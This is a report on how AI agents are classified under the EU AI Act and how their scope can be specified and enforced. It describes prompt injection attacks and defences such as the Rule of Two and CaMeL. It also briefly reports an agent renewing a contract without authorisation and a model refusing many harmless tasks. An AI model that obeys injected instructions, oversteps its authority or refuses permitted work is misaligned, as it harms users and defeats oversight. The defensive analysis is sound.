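Smith (2026) pointed out in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the paragraph departs from what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. BSA objects that this paragraph and two others "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". Its members rely on contracts and product documents to tell customers what a product is not for, and it wants the Commission to give examples of when these are sufficient. BSA also argues that providers often can't see or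 control what customers do with a general tool, so a customer that chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it.

Some lawyers reach a similar conclusion by arguing that the user sets the purpose. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) applies this argument to tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, but accepts that paragraph 12 creates a presumption against providers that market their tools broadly.

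The view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines the purpose by what the provider specifies. It has a better basis in Article 25, under which anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. But a customer can change the purpose only if the new use was not already part of it. If a provider sells an agent for any office task, an employer that uses it to screen applicants has arguably not changed its purpose, but the employer has changed it if the provider genuinely excluded hiring. Paragraph 12 therefore helps determine which company has the duties.

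The strongest reply to the industry is *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* by abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Act's Advisory Forum. It argues that paragraph 12 doesn't make every capable system high-risk, because a provider can avoid that classification by genuinely limiting high-risk uses. A provider can also comply for the high-risk parts alone, or treat the whole system as high-risk. It also argues that providers can't claim such limits are impossible, since they already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons.

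That comparison shows that a provider can restrict a general model, but it understates the difficulty. Ranking CVs closely resembles the office agent's intended work, such as comparing bids from suppliers. A refusal broad enough to catch every hiring request would probably block other, legitimate requests. Even so, abeldantas is right that a provider shouldn't be able to advertise an agent for everything and disclaim the uses that carry duties.

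It is unclear how much a provider must do beyond writing consistent documents. BSA (2026) complained in September that the draft makes a general system high-risk whenever its provider fails to prevent a possible high-risk use. Paragraph 12 alone doesn't go that far, because it concerns how a provider presents its product. The draft's election examples come closer to the rule BSA describes. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) notes that in these examples, a general chatbot stays outside the high-risk category if it tells users it cannot give voting advice. EPD infers that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool, and asks the Commission to state the rule explicitly. Until the Commission does, a cautious provider would exclude high-risk uses in all its materials and make the agent refuse them.

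The Commission may still change the text. Its consultation closed on 23 July, and EPD expected final guidelines by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) did not include them in its 24 November list of official developments.

### Classifying the two agents

The booking agent is easy to classify. The European Commission lists medical appointment scheduling among its examples of uses that are not high-risk, because it does not relate to life-threatening emergencies. The agent falls outside Annex III, so the software firm doesn't need the exemption for narrow procedural tasks or the registration that comes with it. The firm must still make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI system, under transparency rules that have applied since August 2026.

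The classification changes if the agent starts to rank emergency patients. The draft treats a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk even when it makes no clinical assessment or diagnosis. The exemption would not apply, since ranking patients requires a judgement about each one, and using health data to predict how urgently a patient needs care probably counts as profiling. If the agent also assessed symptoms, it might qualify as a medical device and become high-risk through the rules on regulated products.

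The case is harder when a patient mentions chest pain while booking an appointment. The agent could show every patient the same notice with the emergency number, without assessing anyone. An agent that reads the message, decides it is urgent and alerts medical staff looks more like one of the draft's high-risk examples, a chatbot that triggers emergency services in a medical institution. A supplier might leave out this feature to avoid the high-risk rules, even though it could save a life. The Commission should address this case in the final guidelines.

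Whoever makes the change has the provider's duties. If the software firm adds emergency ranking in an update, it is the provider of a high-risk system. If the clinic adds it by rewriting the agent's instructions, Article 25 makes the clinic the provider. The software firm would then normally have to cooperate and give the clinic the information it needs to comply. The firm does not have to do so if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system, and the clinic could then have all the duties of a provider without the documents to fulfil them.

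The office agent's classification depends first on how its provider markets it. If the provider advertises help with any task and excludes nothing, paragraph 12 would make the agent high-risk even before any employee uses it. If the provider consistently excludes the uses listed in Annex III, the agent would probably not be high-risk, because the annex has no entry for agents with wide access to a company's systems.

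If an employee in the personnel department asks the office agent to pick the best ten of 200 applicants, the agent will be analysing applications and evaluating candidates, which are both listed uses. Under the draft, it is enough that the agent appreciably influences the decision. By contrast, DLA Piper reads the draft as leaving room for tools that only schedule interviews or detect duplicate applications, as long as they do not affect the substance of the decision.

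The employer would probably become the provider if the agent's original provider had excluded hiring as a use. But it isn't clear whether one request from one employee changes the system's purpose or just misuses the system. The campaign group CDT Europe has asked the European Commission to specify when deployers take on a provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

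The table below applies the May 2026 draft, which the Commission may still revise.

| Agent and use | Likely result | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Booking agent, appointments only | Not high-risk | Software firm, for transparency only |
| Booking agent, software firm adds emergency ranking | High-risk | Software firm |
| Booking agent, clinic adds emergency ranking | High-risk | Clinic |
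| Office agent, sold for any task without exclusions | High-risk | The agent's provider |
| Office agent, high-risk uses consistently excluded | Not high-risk | The agent's provider, for transparency only |
| Office agent, hiring excluded, but employer screens applicants with it | High-risk | Probably the employer |

These results determine which safety duties apply. Who compensates an injured patient or a rejected applicant depends instead on national law and the EU's Product Liability Directive.

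### How well the Act's categories fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes regulators can identify a system's boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. They think these assumptions may hold for conventional AI but easily fail for agents, which act and adapt by themselves.

The two examples suggest that the criticism applies much more to general agents. The booking agent's boundary stays clear as long as its tools don't change, while the office agent takes on a new task with every request. The confusion over roles affects both kinds of agent, since a clinic can become a provider by editing a few lines of instructions.

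The Act's duties may also fit agents badly. Gardhouse and colleagues find that its performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) are poorly suited to judging whether an agent can complete a task reliably. They are also sceptical of the Act's requirements for human oversight, because companies build agents to work largely without it. A booking agent that handles 50,000 requests a month would save the clinic little if a receptionist had to approve each one.

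Enforcement is also split between national authorities, which supervise most AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. If a new version of the model made the booking agent unreliable, the national authority would see the wrong appointments, but the AI Office would have the powers over the model's developer. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this kind of divided responsibility could delay intervention, and that governments are struggling to pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents.

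### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws that regulate the developers of the largest models but do not classify agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model must also have broad training data, be designed for general output and be adaptable to many tasks, so a very large weather model would not qualify, just as it does not in the EU.

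Under SB 53, any developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

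Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Both laws face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so companies should check the current status of either statute before relying on it.

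Both laws place duties only on the model's developer, so the software firm, the clinic and the employer would have none. No one's duties under these laws would change if the booking agent began ranking emergency patients or the office agent began screening applicants. American rules on those uses come from other laws. New York City, for example, requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools, whatever the size of the model behind them.

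## Writing a scope statement that can be checked

A scope statement is the written description of an agent's scope that testers, certifiers, insurers and courts compare with what the agent did. It helps them only if it consists of claims that could be shown to be false. The EU's AI Act classifies the booking agent largely by what its provider writes about it, but a description that is good enough for classification may be useless to a tester. For example, "Helps patients with their appointments" would probably keep the agent out of the high-risk category. But if the agent told a patient not to eat before a blood test, nobody could prove from those words that it had exceeded its scope.

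Such claims are rare even in research on agent safety. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for agents that use tools. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and another 19 set only broad goals, such as refusing unsafe requests, without defining "unsafe". Only five set agent-wide rules that an examiner could check against the agent's actions. All five were for agents that do one kind of work, such as an airline agent that may not cancel a ticket once the passenger has flown part of the journey.

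None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had rules of this kind, and 20 of the 25 for domain-specific agents also lacked them. A narrow job makes checkable rules possible, but someone still has to write them. Regulators of vehicles, medical devices and security products have had more time to learn how to do this.

### Automated vehicles

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. The term comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition, which includes limits on the environment, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global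 rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a draft of those rules called for manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

An examiner can test each of these limits. If a manufacturer restricts its vehicle to dry motorways in daylight, the examiner can wet the road or wait for dusk and watch what the vehicle does.

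Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as originally adopted, the manufacturer sets the domain, and the driving system must detect when one of the domain's conditions no longer holds and predict when the vehicle is about to leave the domain. At the boundary, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop and warn the operator, if there is one. The vehicle may continue only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. The vehicle records the time, position, reason and software version for each stop.

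California controls changes more tightly. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) completed new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the disclosed domain and explain how they would react if they ended up there. The manufacturer needs approval before adding a new area or type of road, changing the hours of operation, or raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Most manufacturers must support such an application with at least 25,000 test miles. The state can suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer deploys a self-driving function it did not disclose.

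The comparison with agents fails because no instrument measures the topic of a request, whereas two examiners who look at a speedometer will read the same number. A patient's question such as "Can I eat before I come in on Tuesday?" concerns both an appointment and medical preparation. Software that sorts such questions would probably rely on another language model, which might make the same mistake as the agent. A car also tends to approach its limits gradually, as the light fades or the motorway ends, while a patient can move from dates to drug doses in one sentence. Interface acknowledges that vehicles, unlike agents, are physical and have a narrower scope.

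A safe stop is also harder to define for an agent than for a car. A car that has stopped at the roadside is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving an appointment may have cancelled the old one without booking the new one. Its designers have to decide what counts as a safe stop. For example, they could require the agent to keep the old appointment until it has booked the new one.

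### Medical devices

A manufacturer that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a medical device declares an intended use, usually including the condition and the patients concerned, and the clearance covers only that use. Software cleared to flag possible strokes on brain scans is not cleared to flag tumours, even if the same network can find both. The FDA can look beyond the label to advertising and other evidence of what the seller intends, much as EU regulators do when they establish an AI system's intended purpose.

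A doctor may generally use a cleared device for a purpose outside these limits as part of practising medicine, which is known as off-label use, but the manufacturer may not promote that use without further authorisation. The device doesn't have to detect off-label use, because the law relies on a trained professional to judge whether the use makes sense. The booking agent has no such professional between it and the patient. If a patient asks about a dose, the agent answers directly, so a limit that binds only the seller's advertising would not protect the patient.

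Device regulation offers a better model for updates. A predetermined change control plan lists changes the manufacturer expects to make after clearance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

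According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, which covers an FDA draft for devices in general, a change control plan becomes part of the authorisation and should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

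The clinic's supplier could write a similar plan for adding a clinic site or a language, but it would struggle to write one for the most important change, a new foundation model. A device maker usually controls its own algorithm, but the supplier rents its model and may learn what has changed only when the developer announces the new version. The supplier therefore can't describe the change in advance and can only specify the tests the new model must pass. Until the new model passes, the supplier can keep running the old version if the developer still offers it.

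### Security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. They separate the product from the claims about it. The "target of evaluation" is the product, or part of it, in a particular version and configuration. The "security target" is a document that sets out the threats, the assumptions about where and how people will use the product, and the security functions the product must provide. A laboratory examines the product against that document, and a certification body issues the certificate. A government or a group of buyers can also write a "protection profile", a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, so that competing suppliers have to meet the same ones.

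The certificate no longer provides evidence about the product in use if a buyer installs a different version, changes the settings or breaks one of the assumptions, even though the product keeps working and the buyer may not have broken any law. The assumptions can matter more than the tests. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users, which was reasonable for some offices but not for a computer exposed to the internet. The supplier of a booking agent could make its tests much easier by assuming that patients never try to manipulate the agent, and an insurer should reject a statement that rests on this assumption.

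A laboratory can identify a conventional program by its files and expect the same input to produce the same result. But an agent's model often runs on another company's servers, where the developer may update it without changing its name, and the agent can give different answers to the same question. The scope statement for an agent therefore needs to name the exact model version, and an examiner has to repeat each test many times.

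### The fields of a scope statement

A scope statement for an agent can take several of its fields from these regimes. The permitted tasks correspond to a medical device's intended use, and the allowed changes correspond to the device's change control plan. The rules for vehicles show why the statement should specify when the agent stops and hands over to a person. The statement should also give the agent's exact version and the assumptions made about its users, as under the Common Criteria. It also needs fields for the data the agent may see, the tools it may use, whether each tool can write as well as read, and how much the agent may spend.

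*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a certification scheme with many of the same elements to decide when an online platform should have to accept an agent that operates a user's account. A platform could block an uncertified agent, but could not turn away a certified one merely because it is software. To qualify, an agent would have to take only the data its task needs, respect limits on traffic, act only with the user's explicit authorisation, and keep reliable logs. Its provider would need procedures for incidents such as stolen credentials, and would have to accept responsibility for actions outside the agent's scope.

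Zhang and Xu propose granting permission task by task, so permission to compare products would not cover buying one, and permission to summarise messages would not cover sending one. The requirements would tighten when an agent moves from reading to acting, and again when its actions are irreversible, expensive, legally significant or harmful to other people. Users would have to confirm actions such as deleting important data or sending a medical or legal message.

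This is a good model for the fields on tasks, data and tools. But Zhang and Xu's economic argument supports making access conditional without showing that these requirements are the right ones. None of the requirements covers the model version or later changes, and a scope statement needs both when an agent is narrow only because of how it is configured.

The field for forbidden tasks is the hardest to write because a complete list is unrealistic even for a narrow agent. An automated hazard analysis that Hong and colleagues ran on an assistant for medical records produced 5,138 candidate requirements, many of them overlapping. It is safer to forbid everything the provider has not expressly permitted, and to name only the out-of-scope requests that most resemble permitted ones, because testers need a definite answer for those.

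Some rules also depend on interpretation. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, which leaves the model to decide what counts as asking. The airline could instead block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". A simple program could check that, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

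The clinic would do better to restrict what the agent sends instead of what patients ask. If every reply has to come from a set of approved texts, with blanks for names, dates and times, an examiner can search the logs for any reply that doesn't match. The conversation would be stilted, and the agent could still choose the wrong text, but it could not invent medical advice.

To check whether the agent chose correctly, the examiner needs examples with agreed answers. Hong and colleagues found two nearly identical questions in a benchmark for customer-management agents. The agent was supposed to answer one and refuse the other as a breach of privacy. The clinic could avoid such inconsistencies by asking two receptionists to label 500 real messages independently. If they disagreed about 30, the scope statement would be unclear for 6% of messages, and the clinic should settle those cases before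 anyone tests the agent.

### A statement for the booking agent

The entries below are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | How an examiner could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Show free times; book, move or cancel the patient's own appointments | Compare calendar entries with what patients confirmed |
| Forbidden tasks | Everything else, including advice on symptoms, medicines or urgency, billing, and other patients' appointments | Send the labelled messages; search the logs for replies that match no approved text |
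| Users | Registered patients who enter a one-time code, or AI agents acting for them with the same code | Try to book without a code |
| Data | Names, contact details and appointment times; no medical records | Inspect what the credential opens |
| Tools | One calendar, with read and write access | Try to reach other systems through the agent's account |
| Spending limits | No payments; at most 3 calendar changes per patient and 3,000 in total each day | Exceed each limit on a test copy |
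| Model version | One exact version, with dated copies of the instructions and settings | Compare it with the version in the log of each booking |
| Handing over to a person | The patient asks for one, the code fails twice, the calendar returns an error, or a message falls outside the permitted tasks | Trigger each condition |
| Allowed changes | New clinic sites, opening hours and approved texts, after repeating the tests | Compare current settings with the dated copies |

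The entry for users includes AI agents because, as Reid and colleagues note, a growing share of requests to businesses come from agents or AI browsers acting for consumers. The clinic probably can't tell reliably whether a person or an agent typed a message, so a ban on agents would be hard to check, but a one-time code works for both people and agents.

The spending limits cover calendar changes because a booking agent can do damage without spending money. It handles about 1,700 requests on an average day, so a cap of 3,000 changes leaves room for busy days but stops a fault from cancelling every appointment.

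When the agent hands over, it keeps any existing appointment, sends the patient the clinic's number and the emergency number, and puts the message in the receptionists' queue in order of arrival. It doesn't judge urgency, since ranking patients could make it a high-risk system in the EU. Leaving urgency out makes the statement easier to check, but a patient with chest pain who doesn't call the emergency number may wait behind someone with a billing complaint.

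An examiner could check most of these entries from settings and logs, but the forbidden tasks and the last condition for handing over require somebody to interpret a message. Hong and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern in the rules for three domain-specific agents. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), but only 34 of the 57 for the medical-records assistant. The rest concerned matters such as tone, invented information, the order of steps and common sense. A language model had drafted the medical rules, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a real clinic would need.

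### A statement for the office agent

iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* summarises an international standard for specifying operational design domains. Under that standard, a vehicle at level 5, the highest level of automation, has an unlimited domain because it can operate everywhere. The office agent is similar, and an attempt to write its scope statement leaves several fields incomplete.

| Field | Attempted entry | Result |
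|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Any office task that an employee requests | **Blank in effect**, since almost no request would fall outside it |
| Forbidden tasks | Screening job applicants and other high-risk uses under EU law | **Partial**, because testers can try the named uses but not the unnamed ones |
| Users | The company's 1,000 employees | Complete |
| Data | Whatever the employee's account can open | **Partial**, because the contents change whenever a colleague shares a file |
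| Tools | Email, files, web browser and code execution, all with read and write access | **Partial**, because the list is complete but doesn't limit what the browser and code can do |
| Spending limits | No purchase above $200 without approval | **Partial**, because the agent could buy through a website that has stored a company card |
| Model version | One exact version, with dated instructions and settings | Complete |
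| Handing over to a person | Before paying, deleting files or emailing anyone outside the company | **Partial**, because it covers the named actions but not other sensitive tasks |
| Allowed changes | A new model, after repeating the tests | **Blank in effect**, since no set of tests represents an open-ended range of tasks |

The complete entries describe who uses the agent and which software it runs on. The company could improve some of the other entries by restricting the agent itself. It could block access to the personnel department's folders, remove stored cards from the browser and prevent code from reaching the internet. But the permitted tasks would still be undefined, so a court couldn't use the statement to decide whether a particular task was within scope.

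A company could write a small statement for each request, as in Zhang and Xu's task-by-task permissions. An employee who wants to compare suppliers' bids would give the agent read access to one folder for an hour, without access to email. Hong and colleagues explain why this is hard at scale. If a language model writes the rules for each task, the company is relying on the kind of judgement the rules were supposed to replace. If employees write them, the work soon becomes impractical. At one minute per request, 50,000 requests a month would take about 833 hours, roughly the work of five full-time employees.

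The company could instead write statements for its 20 most common tasks and give the agent read-only access for everything else. Examiners could then check those 20 tasks much as they would check the booking agent's. Reid and colleagues point out that restricting an agent's scope makes it easier to control but far less general. Employees would notice this whenever they needed the agent to act on a request that was not on the list.

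## Restricting what the agent can do

The booking agent's scope statement forbids medical advice, but its model learned a good deal of medicine in training and may give such advice anyway. To prevent this, the supplier could add an instruction or a filter, retrain the model, start with a model that never learned medicine, or limit what the agent can access.

### Instructions and filters

The supplier would put the agent's instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested system prompts on Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. Each prompt named the permitted kinds of task and told the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." When the permitted tasks were mathematics and programming, the model refused only 28% of requests from a mixed set of other tasks,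 and it also refused 16% of the requests it should have answered. Newer models probably do better, but no prompt can guarantee a refusal.

A filter is separate software that checks each request before the model answers. It is usually a classifier, a small model that sorts requests into categories. Yunis and colleagues used a probe, which classifies a request from the language model's internal activity. In the same test, the probe blocked 93% of the out-of-scope requests and wrongly blocked 4% of the permitted ones. When the permitted tasks were mostly classifying and writing text, it blocked 91% of the out-of-scope requests but wrongly blocked 19% of the permitted ones.

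Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's 50,000 monthly requests are out of scope, and its filter matches the better of those two results. The filter would let 70 of them through and block 1,960 legitimate requests, or about 65 a day. The clinic could accept this if the blocked messages went to its receptionists. But the supplier probably can't run a probe on a rented model, so it would need a classifier that works from the text alone, which might do worse.

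A filter can also check replies. If the clinic allows only replies from an approved list, ordinary code can block any others. This is much more reliable than a classifier because it doesn't require interpreting the message.

### Training a model to refuse

Yunis and colleagues define the goal of this training formally. Let *Q* be the set of all possible requests and *D* the permitted ones. A correctly scoped model is a function *f* that answers a request *q* normally if it is in *D* and otherwise refuses, written *f*(*q*) = ⊥. The answers within *D* must also stay as good as before, so a model that refuses everything fails. Ordinary safety training instead forbids a small set of requests and permits the rest.

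They compared three main ways to train such a model, using up to 2,048 permitted and 2,048 forbidden examples:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** gives the model correct answers to permitted requests and a fixed refusal for the others.
- **Preference optimisation** gives it two responses to each request and trains it to favour the right one.
- **Circuit breaking** keeps the model's internal activity steady for permitted requests and pushes it in an unrelated direction for forbidden ones, so that the model can't produce a useful answer.

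The table compares these with the prompt and the probe. In each cell, the first figure is for permitted tasks in classification and writing, and the second is for mathematics and programming.

| Method | Refused out-of-scope requests of kinds used in training | Refused out-of-scope requests of other kinds | Wrongly refused permitted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% | 10% / 16% |
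| Supervised fine-tuning | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% | 1% / 0% |
| Preference optimisation | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% | 1% / 1% |
| Circuit breaking | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% | 10% / 16% |
| Probe | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% | 19% / 4% |

Fine-tuning worked very well on the kinds of request in its examples and poorly on others. A booking agent trained to refuse questions about doses and bills might still draft a patient's legal complaint. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning did best when the forbidden examples were diverse. Circuit breaking did better when they were not, and also held up better against adversarial prompts, but small changes in the training settings could change its results sharply. The researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe.

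Training does not have to make the agent less useful. On the classification and writing tasks, fine-tuning raised the answer quality score from 0.25 to 0.46, because the training also covered the permitted work. But none of these methods guarantees a refusal, and refusal rates varied widely across types of request.

### Removing abilities from the model

A model that has learned to refuse medical questions still contains the medical knowledge. A developer who wants a model without that knowledge can leave the subject out of the training data, try to erase the knowledge after training, or cut a smaller model out of a larger one.

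In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a sensitive area of biology out of the training data. A keyword list flagged documents with at least two suspect terms, and in one version a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. The filters removed about 8% of documents from the main training stage and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did much worse on questions about the removed subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

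The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that existing techniques for making models resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps or fewer. These techniques include unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. One explanation, from earlier research they quote, is that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

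When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on booking conversations could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard such as circuit breaking.

Data filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about the subject removed from their training data when the test included a passage containing the answer. A booking agent whose model had learned no medicine could likewise repeat a dose from a leaflet that a patient pasted into the chat. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage.

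The clinic's supplier couldn't filter the training data, because only the company that trains a model from scratch can do that. A model trained without any medical text might also do a receptionist's job poorly, since the job requires telling a cardiologist from a dermatologist. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of small models, so it may not carry over to the much larger models that most agents use.

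Training a model only on the narrow task it is meant to perform can fail. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports an experiment with small neural networks and an artificial puzzle that combined four simpler ones. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined puzzle alone learned it, but 27 of 40 did when the training included the simpler puzzles. Some narrow skills may therefore depend on broader training. However, the paper calls the puzzle "fairly contrived" and points out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

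The alternative is pruning, which deletes the parts of a trained network that a chosen task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues found that skills were often spread across the network and tangled together. After they pruned a puzzle-solving network to keep one skill and remove another, a little further training often brought back part of the unwanted skill. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero, the unwanted skill didn't return, however much of the network they pruned.

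Their results for language models are less encouraging. They pruned a version of Llama with about a billion parameters to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Pruning still took less compute than training a small Python model from scratch. But they didn't test whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities, so a supplier can't cite this result as evidence that a pruned model is narrow.

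### Tools, credentials and caps

Limits on reach restrict what other software will do for the agent, without changing the model itself. An allow-list names the tools the agent may call, a narrow credential restricts what each tool can access, and a cap limits how often or how much the agent can use them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that cover one task and soon expire, an inventory of approved tools that records what each should do, and payment limits enforced by the payment system itself. It distinguishes these enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action and recommends asking a person. It warns that advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

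The booking agent's calendar credential could give it access only to the current patient's appointments and a list of free times without names. With the daily cap in its scope statement, a fault could cause at most 3,000 wrong changes in a day. That would still seriously disrupt the clinic, but the clinic and its insurer could plan for a known maximum, which a system prompt can't guarantee.

These limits barely hinder the booking agent, because it never needs another tool, but they hinder a general agent more. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that enforcing permissions outside the model reduced performance by 8.6 percentage points in one interactive setting.

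Limits on reach can fail even when the software enforces them perfectly. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and renews it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. Similarly, the booking agent could cancel an appointment that the patient only asked about.

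A tool update can give a read-only connection write access, so OpenAI recommends blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them. Permissions that each looked reasonable when approved can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential files and send email can leak those files.

### The rule of two

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it an unsolved weakness in all language models and proposes a limit on combinations of permissions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

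- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to get instructions to the agent, data worth taking, and a way to send it out. If a task creates all three conditions, Meta says the agent should not work without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. One of its examples is a travel assistant that reads the web and holds a customer's personal details, so a person must confirm every reservation or payment.

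The booking agent appears to break the rule because patients can type anything, the calendar holds private information, and the agent changes appointments. A credential limited to the current patient's appointments would remove most of the agent's access to private information, so an attacker could not reach other patients' data. The clinic could also have ordinary software send each proposed change to the patient's phone for confirmation. This would protect a patient who pasted text containing a hidden instruction, without requiring a receptionist to approve every change.

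The office agent has all three properties in much of its ordinary work, because it reads emails from strangers, opens company files and sends messages. Meta suggests that an agent can sometimes safely change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This would work for research, but not for answering a customer's email using a confidential price list. Somebody would have to approve that reply, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings without reading them.

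The rule also defends only against serious prompt injection. Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent can satisfy the rule and still work outside its own scope.

### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

CaMeL is a 2025 design that lets an agent read untrusted text without taking orders from it. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to summarise yesterday's meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, the design divides the work between two models:

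1. A planning model sees the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to the colleague.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and can check security policies before every tool call.

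If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model may copy it into the summary, but the program has no step that emails a stranger. This design guarantees that untrusted data can't add steps to the plan, but the data can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes and corrupt what it sends. For example, if the program looked up the colleague's address in the notes, an attacker could change the address. Preventing that requires a policy about who may receive the data.

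The main drawback is that the planning model must fix its program before it reads any data. If the notes are split across two files, an ordinary agent opens the second, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on teams of agents with no security policies switched on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when no attack was present.

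| Model | Industrial maintenance tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Office, banking and travel tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |

Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks in the second set. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. CaMeL generally reduced task completion less for the two newest models than for the older ones, so the reduction may keep shrinking.

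With the policies switched on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), because its restrictions made many of them impossible. An adapted version of CaMeL tested in *SecureClaw* (2026) stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that some attacks through displayed content, such as fake cookie banners, remained difficult to stop.

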